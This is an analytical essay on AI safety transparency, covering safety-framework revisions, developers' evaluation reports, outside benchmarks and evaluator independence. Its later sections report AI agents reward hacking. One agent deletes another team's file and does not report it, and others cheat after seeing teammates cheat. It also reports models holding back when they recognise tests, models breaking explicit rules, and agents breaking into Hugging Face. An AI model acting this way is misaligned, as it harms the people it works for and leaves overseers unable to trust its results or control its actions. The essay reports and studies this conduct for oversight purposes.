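
Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve self-driving cars or advanced driver assistance. The first release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. NHTSA warned readers not to compare the companies, partly because it did not know how many miles their vehicles had driven. Teslas also send crash data to the company automatically, while other carmakers may hear of a crash only from the customer, so Tesla's count may have been higher partly because it learned of more of its crashes.

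Waymo publishes its mileage, which the crash reports lack and which is needed to calculate a crash rate. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, combined the two and estimated that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo benefits from a favorable result, but outsiders can at least check the crashes against NHTSA's data.

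The reports have also revealed that a company was hiding something. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's permits that month. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and separately admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Investigators could compare the company's account with video from the car.

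### What separates the useful systems from the empty ones

| System | Fixed format | Independent measurement | Who analyzes the reports | Protection for reporters | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | One form per chemical | Air monitors, for some chemicals | EPA staff, press, researchers | None | Fines |
| Hospital incident reporting | Definitions vary | Reviews of medical records, about once a decade | Mostly the hospitals | Confidentiality for reports to patient safety organizations | Payment cuts for some failures |
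| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Standard form, free narrative | Tracking data, little used before 2025 | Expert staff at NASA | Anonymity, limited immunity | None, since reporting is voluntary |
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Standard results form | Registry shows what is missing | Government reviewers, outside researchers | None | Large fines, unused as of 2020 |
| Local Law 144 | Standard ratios | None until the state's audit | Few city staff | None | Small fines, mostly after complaints |
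| Automated vehicles | Good for crashes, poor for disengagements | Video, police reports | NHTSA investigators | None | Fines, suspended permits |

A fixed format helps only if someone other than the reporter defines what to count. Crashes and pounds of lead meet this condition reasonably well, but disengagements of self-driving systems do not, and neither does patient harm when each hospital defines it differently. The American AI laws leave developers to judge whether a model's deception is serious enough to report, which is more like hospitals reporting patient harm than factories reporting pounds of lead.

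Independent measurement probably matters most, because without it nobody can tell how well the rest of a reporting system is working. Hospitals trusted their incident reporting systems, and it took a review of medical records by the inspector general to show that those systems had missed 86% of the harm. The measurement does not have to be continuous or cover everyone, since this review looked at only a few hundred patients.

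The Washington collision shows why an agency needs staff who look for patterns. The FAA had more data than any other regulator in the table, but its reviewers checked events one at a time for rule violations. NASA's analysts look for what could go wrong next and report it to someone who can fix it.

Protecting people who report problems can conflict with enforcement, since people are less candid with an agency that may punish them. Aviation separates the two jobs by having NASA receive self-reports while the FAA keeps its power to punish. Reporters' immunity from penalties does not cover crimes or accidents. Some environmental regulators similarly reduce penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. California, by contrast, sends AI incident reports to its emergency office, which can share them with the attorney general, who can sue.

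Companies have to believe that somebody will notice a missing report, but enforcement does not have to be harsh. A fine of $10,000 a day had a limited effect on clinical trial sponsors who had never seen anyone pay it. Cruise paid far less than many late sponsors could in theory have owed, but it lost its permits and had to take its cars off California's streets.

### Where the comparisons with AI fail

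Pilots can report hazards anonymously because there are so many of them. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a useful description of an incident would usually reveal which one was involved. An agency that removed enough detail to protect the company might also remove what other developers needed to learn. The small number of reports also rules out statistical checks, such as Benford's law, that work on data from thousands of factories. Pilots are also on board the plane, so they have a stronger reason to want a hazard fixed than a company worried about a competitor does.

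In other ways, a small industry makes oversight easier. New York City cannot easily find out which of its many employers use a hiring algorithm, but the large AI developers are well known, and an inspector could visit them all in a month.

AI models change quickly, which weakens two other comparisons. Lead hasn't changed since 1986, so a factory's reports on it can be compared across decades. A clinical trial tests a fixed treatment, and its result is still useful after a year's delay, but an AI developer may have replaced a model twice by then. Developers also run many tests, revise them as they go and can choose afterward which ones to describe. Registering the important tests in advance, as trial sponsors do, would make missing results visible, but the results would have to be due within weeks instead of a year.

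The hardest problem is that the worst events are rare. The inspector general's 770 patients suffered 299 harmful events, enough to estimate what share hospitals miss. Self-driving cars cover millions of miles and have minor crashes regularly, so they can be compared with human drivers. California's AI law mainly concerns events that could kill more than 50 people, and a few years without one would be very weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of such an event were 63% a year, there would be a 5% chance of three years without one (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard, three quiet years could not rule out a risk that high.

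Regulators would therefore have to count smaller, more frequent events, such as an AI agent bypassing a restriction or altering a log. Borrowing from the hospital studies, an inspector could draw a random sample of the records of a developer's internal AI agents, have experts identify the troubling cases, and check how many the company had noticed. This would give a rate for such cases and an estimate of how many the company's own reports leave out. No American state law gives an agency the power to do this, though the European AI Office's powers come closer.

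## What have published safety frameworks revealed so far?

Developers were publishing safety frameworks before any law required them, so researchers have more of these documents to study than of any other disclosure covered by the new laws. Even without access to a company, researchers can compare its promises with those of other companies, track how they change between versions, and check whether its model releases match them.

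### What the companies promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and who makes the decisions. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or a described scenario. Firm promises scored higher than statements that the company "may consider" doing something.

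Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so it is fairer to compare each company with the best work of all twelve. A company that matched the strongest commitment among them on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

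In governance, a company that copied the best existing commitments would have scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%, the widest gap in any area. In risk analysis, copying the best commitments would have earned only 39%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates problems that lack a scientific consensus from failures to apply practices that experts already agree on. Weak governance looks like a failure to apply known practices, since at least one company has already committed to many of them. Legislators could require a risk committee now, but they would have more trouble requiring a numerical limit on acceptable risk, because all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

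This is useful guidance for a legislature, but it concerns only what companies wrote. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for having a threshold even if the company had set it too high to catch a dangerous model, and gave no credit for good practices that a company did not publish. Companies also may not follow their frameworks. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results.

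The rankings also depend on what the scorers choose to count. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and DeepMind 20% because it looked at a wider range of practices. The researchers disclose that their own organization, SaferAI, helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

### Openness is not safety

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly. Its researchers award a company up to 100 points, one for each piece of information it discloses about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Bommasani and colleagues relied on the 2024 edition when they argued in the California report that voluntary openness had fallen short. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score had since fallen almost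 to its initial level.

| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers gathered public information | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers gathered the rest | 41 | 95 |

The averages make the rise and fall in openness look neater than it was. Much of the 2024 improvement came from asking companies to write reports, which let them earn points by publishing new information. The 2025 edition changed many of the 100 indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Among companies scored in both editions, Amazon lost 2 points, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29, but these comparisons are still affected by the change in indicators.

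Some companies became more secretive, though. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though its overall score was among the highest.

IBM earned the record score of 95 by answering more questions, including six that no other company answered. Scores don't depend on whether the answers are reassuring. In 2024, for instance, several companies disclosed new information by stating that they had used no human labor to create training data. A company could in principle earn the points for risk evaluation by disclosing alarming results, while a competitor with a safer model could lose them by not disclosing its results. Legislators can use the index to see which information companies withhold when disclosure is voluntary, such as the sources of their training data and the effects of their models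 after release, but not to decide which models need restricting.

### Promises that change between versions

A framework commits a company only until the company revises it. SB 53 then requires the company to justify the revision, but readers may not be able to tell from the justification which promises have changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens.

Zhu collected every public version he could find of the twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had published more than one version. He compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, including new ones. He counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, who would see the results, or what would follow from them. He counted a change from "must" to "may", for example, but not rewording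 that kept the same force.

He then read whatever the company had published to explain the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. Each material change fell into one of three groups. The company's account might identify the change and its direction (*A*), mention the commitment or its general subject without stating the direction or substance (*P*), or not identify it at all (*S*). Zhu's silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

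strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

lenient rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

OpenAI's earlier safety framework contained 41 commitments. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI weakened, removed or moved 30 of them, strengthened two and left nine materially unchanged. It also added ten, bringing the total to 42 material changes. The twelve items in its changelog clearly identified 18 of these changes, partly identified 14 and missed 10. The rate of unreported changes is therefore 57% (24/42) on a strict count, which includes the partly identified changes, and 24% (10/42) on a lenient count, which excludes them.

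One change that none of the twelve items mentioned concerned outside scrutiny. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models, but the new version contained only a discretionary clause on third-party testing.

| Revised framework | Date | Material changes | Identified | Partly identified | Missed | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
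| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
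| Naver 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The other four pairs are missing from the table because they belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions.

Longer explanations did not make changes to the safety frameworks much easier to find. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 of its framework and clearly identified a third of the changes. Google DeepMind published 358 words about version 3.1 of its framework and identified about half of the changes.

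Companies loosened their existing commitments more often than they tightened them. Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. That share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes.

On the strict reading, companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that loosened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. On the lenient reading, the difference almost disappears. It seems that companies usually mention the general subject of a weakened commitment but are less likely to say that it was weakened. Zhu draws no conclusion about their motives, since changelog writers may simply be most interested in what they added.

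### Did the legal duty make revisions clearer?

The strict rate rose from 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 to 67% in the five after it, and the lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. So companies did not become clearer once the law required them to justify their changes.

This comparison can't establish that the law made matters worse. Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver appear only in the later group, so the increase may reflect which companies happened to revise. Only two companies had revisions both before and after the date. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%.

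The method also has weaknesses. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and ran the reliability checks, and they are made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The strict figure still looks fairly stable, because two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments and got strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with his 58%.

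The lenient figure is much less secure. It was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and 30% afterward, because he moved many changes from "missed" to "partly identified". Both rates also fall, to 49% and 20%, if we count changed sections instead of individual commitments. Nobody has calculated the same rate for another industry, so we can't tell whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

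### Complaints about OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued twice in 2026 that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by not following its own framework.

The first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February. OpenAI rated the model's ability to help with cyberattacks as "High" under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

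OpenAI conceded that the wording in its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for such independence. The company had written the rule, interpreted it in the system card when releasing the model, and chosen the tests that decided whether it applied. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that two outside readers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the original wording clear, and that no independent body settles such disputes before a release. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

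In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets its legal obligations. In it, OpenAI commits to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint that OpenAI then published no tiers for its next three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

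OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices fit the law. OpenAI had published evaluations under the older framework, and its *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. However, the Midas Project says the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, and only someone with access to its records could rule that out.

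In mid-November, California sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies. Its caption names California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, though an unfair competition claim in California can rest on violations of other statutes. The suit arose from cyberattacks by OpenAI's models during testing and is not a ruling on either of the Midas Project's complaints.

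### The advantage of a vague promise

The two complaints illustrate why a company might prefer vague promises. In February, OpenAI could answer that its wording was ambiguous. By September, it had promised specific tiers in specific categories, so anyone who read the system card could see that they were missing. Being specific made the promise more useful to outsiders, but also easier to use against the company.

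Some revisions fit this pattern. Until June 2026, xAI promised to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. Outsiders could check this promise by running the test themselves. xAI replaced it with general criteria for acceptable risk. Microsoft used to review its framework every six months and now promises to do so every twelve, the minimum under SB 53. In its changelog, Microsoft described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" and did not mention that the reviews would become less frequent.

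Companies can also separate their legal commitments from their broader voluntary ones. In December 2025, Anthropic published a compliance framework for regulators that Stelling and colleagues considered less comprehensive than its older voluntary policy. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. If regulators can enforce only the document written for them, a company can maintain more ambitious commitments without being legally bound by them. It is not yet clear whether California will accept this separation.

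But companies were making vague promises and weakening precise ones before they faced any fines. In September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, Google DeepMind changed one of its thresholds for dangerous AI research. The old threshold was AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new one required only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Across the twelve pairs that Zhu compared, 78% of the changes made to existing commitments before January 2026 loosened them, compared with 72% of those made afterward.

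Companies may have other reasons to loosen a promise. Anthropic said it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally because it wanted commitments that were achievable in the current environment, and a company that expects competitors to carry on could make that decision without any law. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably stronger reasons for caution.

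Companies have an incentive to be vague, but the evidence so far does not show that SB 53 has made frameworks vaguer overall. How specific frameworks are will depend largely on how little detail officials accept. LawAI describes a similar question under California's training data law, where OpenAI and Anthropic posted very general disclosures. If the attorney general treats these as sufficient, other companies will have little reason to publish more. A state could counter this by requiring a minimum level of detail, and New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" gives its new office some basis for doing so.

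### What rules could rest on frameworks?

Relevance is the only one of the five tests of usable evidence that safety frameworks clearly meet. Companies disclose which dangers they take seriously, what thresholds they would set, and what they say they would do if a threshold were crossed. A legislator deciding whether to require risk committees or outside audits can use the frameworks to see which companies already promise them.

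Companies usually publish frameworks before the models they apply to, but SB 53 allows them 30 days to publish a change, so an official may be relying on a promise that the company has already dropped. For example, Meta ended its ban on releasing "High" risk models in April 2026, though it stated the change openly. It now allows release if it has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk.

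Published safety frameworks are not comparable enough to base a common rule on, because companies use different thresholds and often describe them in words such as "severe" that have no agreed measure. Outsiders can read what a company promised but can seldom check whether it kept the promise. The documents are also incomplete. When Stelling and colleagues assessed them in 2025, six companies that had agreed to publish frameworks had not done so. The twelve companies that had published theirs scored almost nothing for looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed.

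Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. For OpenAI's 2025 revision, one entry might list outside research and government access as weaker, because it was formerly a commitment and is now at the company's discretion. An auditor could then see that the company had changed the commitment, rather than treating the new version as if it had always been the standard.

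Companies could comply easily, because they already have both versions. Anthropic has published a redline, a marked-up copy showing each deletion and insertion, for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two unclear. But a redline also marks every trivial edit, without distinguishing the ones that matter. Anthropic did not publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision.

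The European AI Office could compare versions of companies' safety frameworks without a new law, because companies that signed the European code must send it each updated framework within five business days. In the United States, requiring companies to list old and new wording would probably be easier to defend under the First Amendment than requiring them to label their own changes "weaker", which is closer to a judgment. Officials or researchers could add those labels.

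A list would not show whether a company had kept its promises, and it could encourage vagueness. If every retreat from a precise promise becomes public, a cautious company may avoid making precise promises. The list would therefore work best if promises also had to meet a minimum level of detail.

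## Can developers' evaluation results be compared and checked?

Safety frameworks depend on test results. A company that promises tighter security once a model can help someone build a biological weapon has to test for that ability. It usually designs the test, runs it and interprets the result itself. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize these results but doesn't specify a format. Before basing a rule on the results, an official would want to know whether a score of 40% means the same thing at two companies and whether anyone outside the company can confirm the score.

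### What goes into a score

Testers make many choices before a model produces a score, and each one can change the result.

| Choice | How it affects the result |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Picking one right answer from a list is easier than finding every right answer |
| Elicitation | Better prompts or further training bring out more of a model's ability |
| Tools | A model with a code editor and a terminal can do things that the same model cannot do in a chat window |
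| Attempts | A score rises if a task counts as solved when any of several attempts succeeds |
| Safeguards | With safeguards on, the test measures what a user can get; with them off, it measures what the model could do for someone who had removed them |
| Model version | A company may test an early version and release a later one |
| Threshold | The same score may trigger extra safeguards at one company and nothing at another |

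Two equally capable models can get very different scores just because their developers allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose each model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. The probability that a model fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it succeeds at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time. A company that allows one attempt could therefore accurately report a success rate of 10%, while a company that allows ten could accurately report 65%.

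Attempts are rarely independent in practice. A model may always solve one task in ten and never solve the other nine, in which case its score stays at 10% however often it tries. An agent that learns from its failures could do better than the 65% expected from ten independent attempts. Readers therefore can't calculate the ten-attempt success rate from the single-attempt rate, or the reverse, so a company that wants them to understand its results has to report both. The ten-attempt rate matters more when an attacker can easily keep trying, and the single-attempt rate matters more when the company will close the attacker's account after the first try.

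Reports of no successes are also easy to misread. Suppose a model fails all 50 trials of a dangerous task. If its true success rate were 5.8%, it would have a 5% chance of failing every time (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, the result can't rule out a success rate of almost 6%. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have a 45% chance of producing at least one success. The developer would need about 300 trials without a success to rule out a rate of 1% by the same standard.

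### Three reports on biological risk

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it report, among other things, how many questions a test contained, which version of the model was tested, which safeguards were active, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, how uncertain the score is and how human experts performed. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies and none for the rest.

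In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these spring 2025 reports partly because they were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, and no report met any of the other seven. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of what result would have changed the company's conclusion.

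| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the Virology Capabilities Test | Choose one answer | Choose all correct answers | Choose one answer |
| Human expert score on that test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labeled confidence interval on that test | No | No | Yes |
| Criteria at least partly met on a single test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | 11 of 23 at most | 5 of 19 at most |

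All three scorers helped write STREAM, so they graded companies against their own idea of a good report. They did send their judgments to the companies before publishing, and accept that reasonable people could score some items differently.

The virology test, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, shows how much the missing details can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% when they had to choose a single answer. SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later gave both models the harder version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio had not yet recommended the harder version when OpenAI published its report, but anyone who relied on that report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this work.

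Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, they found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This makes the results look much more alarming, but the virology comparison is unfair to the experts because they took a harder version of the test than Gemini did.

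Anthropic's report included a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons but no sample question. Readers could not tell whether the model had recalled facts or planned a series of steps, and the ability to plan is much more worrying.

Reports on hacking ability differed even more. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic's system card gave results for a public benchmark called Cybench, three simulated networks, and 58 hacking challenges in five categories. Meta's card for its Llama model gave few details and no numbers. By November, the institute was listing a partly different set of tests for Anthropic, including 23 new private challenges. Readers could still compare Anthropic's newer models with its older ones on Cybench, which remained on the list.

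These reports are several model generations old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But in a much wider 2026 count from EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a public database of benchmark results, 78% of results left at least one applicable detail of the setup undisclosed, most often the maximum output length. Without those details, nobody can properly rerun the test. The database covers thousands of models, so the figure describes AI testing in general and may overstate how much frontier developers leave out.

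*Evaluation Cards* (2026), the paper behind the database, warns developers not to present a complete report as proof of a good test. A company could satisfy every item on a checklist by describing a worthless test in full detail, though readers would then have the information they need to see that it was worthless.

### One test for every model

A single outside tester can avoid most of these problems by giving every model the same test. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker of such tests on December 1, 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task instead of doing it properly. It tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a large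 file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan tested 20 models on the same 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%. Comparing the companies' own reports could not have produced this ranking, because each company would have chosen its own scenarios and definition of cheating.

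Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also measures how well safeguards hold up against people who want help with biological weapons. A single attack succeeded 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attacks were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 25% and 47%, respectively. An official needs both these figures and the tests in the companies' reports, which measured what the models knew, because a model that knows little about viruses may pose little danger even if its safeguards are weak.

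The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of the leading models is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Each score is an average over scenarios that Gray Swan selected, and a run counts as cheating whether the damage was trivial or serious, so the 0.8% does not estimate how often Astra cheats its customers. The ranking also changes with the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

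An agent's surroundings can affect its behavior even more than the choice of scenario does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A company that uses large teams of agents could therefore see far more cheating than a test of individual agents would suggest.

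Outsiders can check only part of Gray Swan's work. It publishes its results for each model for free but keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its staff wrote *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) with employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties aren't evidence that Gray Swan favored OpenAI, whose model ranked first, but a regulator who wanted to use the ranking should ask a body without such ties to inspect the private items.

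A second outside test would help if it measured the same thing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has also counted cheating, but its rates cover different behavior from Gray Swan's. AISI counted cheating only in hacking tests, when an agent went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Every model AISI tested tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used another AI model to search the records for cheating and treats its rates as minimums because that model may have missed some cases.

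### When models recognize a test

Using the same test across developers has little value if a model behaves differently during testing. Models increasingly recognize tests and exploit loopholes in them, and Bengio and colleagues warn that developers could therefore miss dangerous abilities before release.

Suppose the model in the earlier example, which failed all 50 trials, had recognized 40 of them as tests and held back. Only the other ten trials would be evidence of its behavior in real use, and ten failures can't rule out a success rate of 26%. The testers would not normally know which ten trials to count, or that they should discard any. Running another 500 trials of the same kind would reduce the error from chance but would not remove the error caused by the model holding back.

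Cheating, by contrast, can inflate a score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, searched the records of past benchmark runs and found agents that had solved tasks by looking up information they were not supposed to have, so their scores overstated their ability. Readers can't tell from a score alone whether a model cheated, held back, or did neither.

Clearer instructions will probably not be enough, because two models in AISI's tests understood what the testers wanted and still broke the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

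Training may also make the problem worse. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, points out that companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests (Cotra 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A model that has only learned to pass looks the same in a summary table as a safe one.

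The full transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions step by step, offer a partial remedy. AISI and NIST both had AI tools search transcripts for cheating, and NIST had people confirm each case it reported. Developers could state in their model reports how many transcripts they searched, what they looked for and how many runs they discarded. This would expose the cruder cases, though it would miss any suspicions that a model left out of its written reasoning. It would take little extra work because the companies already have the records.

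### From reading a report to working inside the company

Outsiders can check a developer's claims in several ways, which differ mainly in how much access they need.

| What the checker does | Who does it | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the report against a checklist | Researchers, journalists | Missing details, weakly supported conclusions | Whether the company ran the test as described |
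| Tests the released model | Gray Swan, academics, government institutes | How the public version behaves | Internal models, versions without safeguards |
| Tests the model before release | Government institutes, invited evaluators | Dangerous abilities while the company can still delay | Anything that takes longer than the time allowed |
| Compares company records with its promises | Illinois auditors from 2028 | Whether the company followed its framework | Whether the framework was any good |
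| Reads internal transcripts and runs new experiments | Evaluators working inside the company | How and why a result came about | Events outside the agreed scope |

The best recent example of deep access came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at OpenAI's offices, reading the agents' transcripts and running their own experiments. OpenAI had planned on two days, but it invited them back after they questioned how it had put together the data, and again after they complained that the data was incomplete. The investigators believe the extra transcripts greatly strengthened their findings. An auditor who saw only the original data would have written a weaker report and might not have known it.

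However, OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It chose the period to examine, June 26 to July 13, and the researchers concentrated on the last week. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) notes that OpenAI's teams had seen signs of agents taking unexpected actions as early as May. The three researchers also had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, which is a lot even with AI help.

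A government could remove some of these limits by law. The European AI Office has the power to demand documents and test models, and could choose when to do so. In the United States, outsiders get this kind of access only when a company invites them.

### Who pays the evaluator?

METR took no fee from OpenAI for that investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Rerunning tests on frontier models is so expensive that few evaluators could pay for it themselves.

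Donations create a less obvious link between evaluators and developers. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, received 6% of its 2025 revenue from personal donations by OpenAI employees and 32% from personal donations by Anthropic employees. It took nothing directly from AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations. These figures come from Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, which follows a standard called AEF-1. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, wrote AEF-1 to set minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The standard requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

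In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's members are too close to the industry they evaluate. He traces their funding to the same wealthy donors and foundations and finds people who have moved between the companies, the foundations and the evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he objects that AEF-1's employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. An evaluator could leave a company, review its model and receive a job offer from it during the review.

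His evidence shows close ties, but not that anyone softened a report because of them. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them learned how at one of the companies. Strictly barring former employees would leave the work to people who know less. A waiting period and full disclosure seem a better compromise, at least until more people have the skills.

Bak-Coleman's objection about access is harder to answer. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be less critical of the company, even if the company pays them nothing, and a list of donors would not reveal this incentive. Governments could weaken it by giving evaluators a legal right of access, so that a company could not punish a critical report by denying future access. They could also choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry. New York already makes large developers pay for its oversight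 office.

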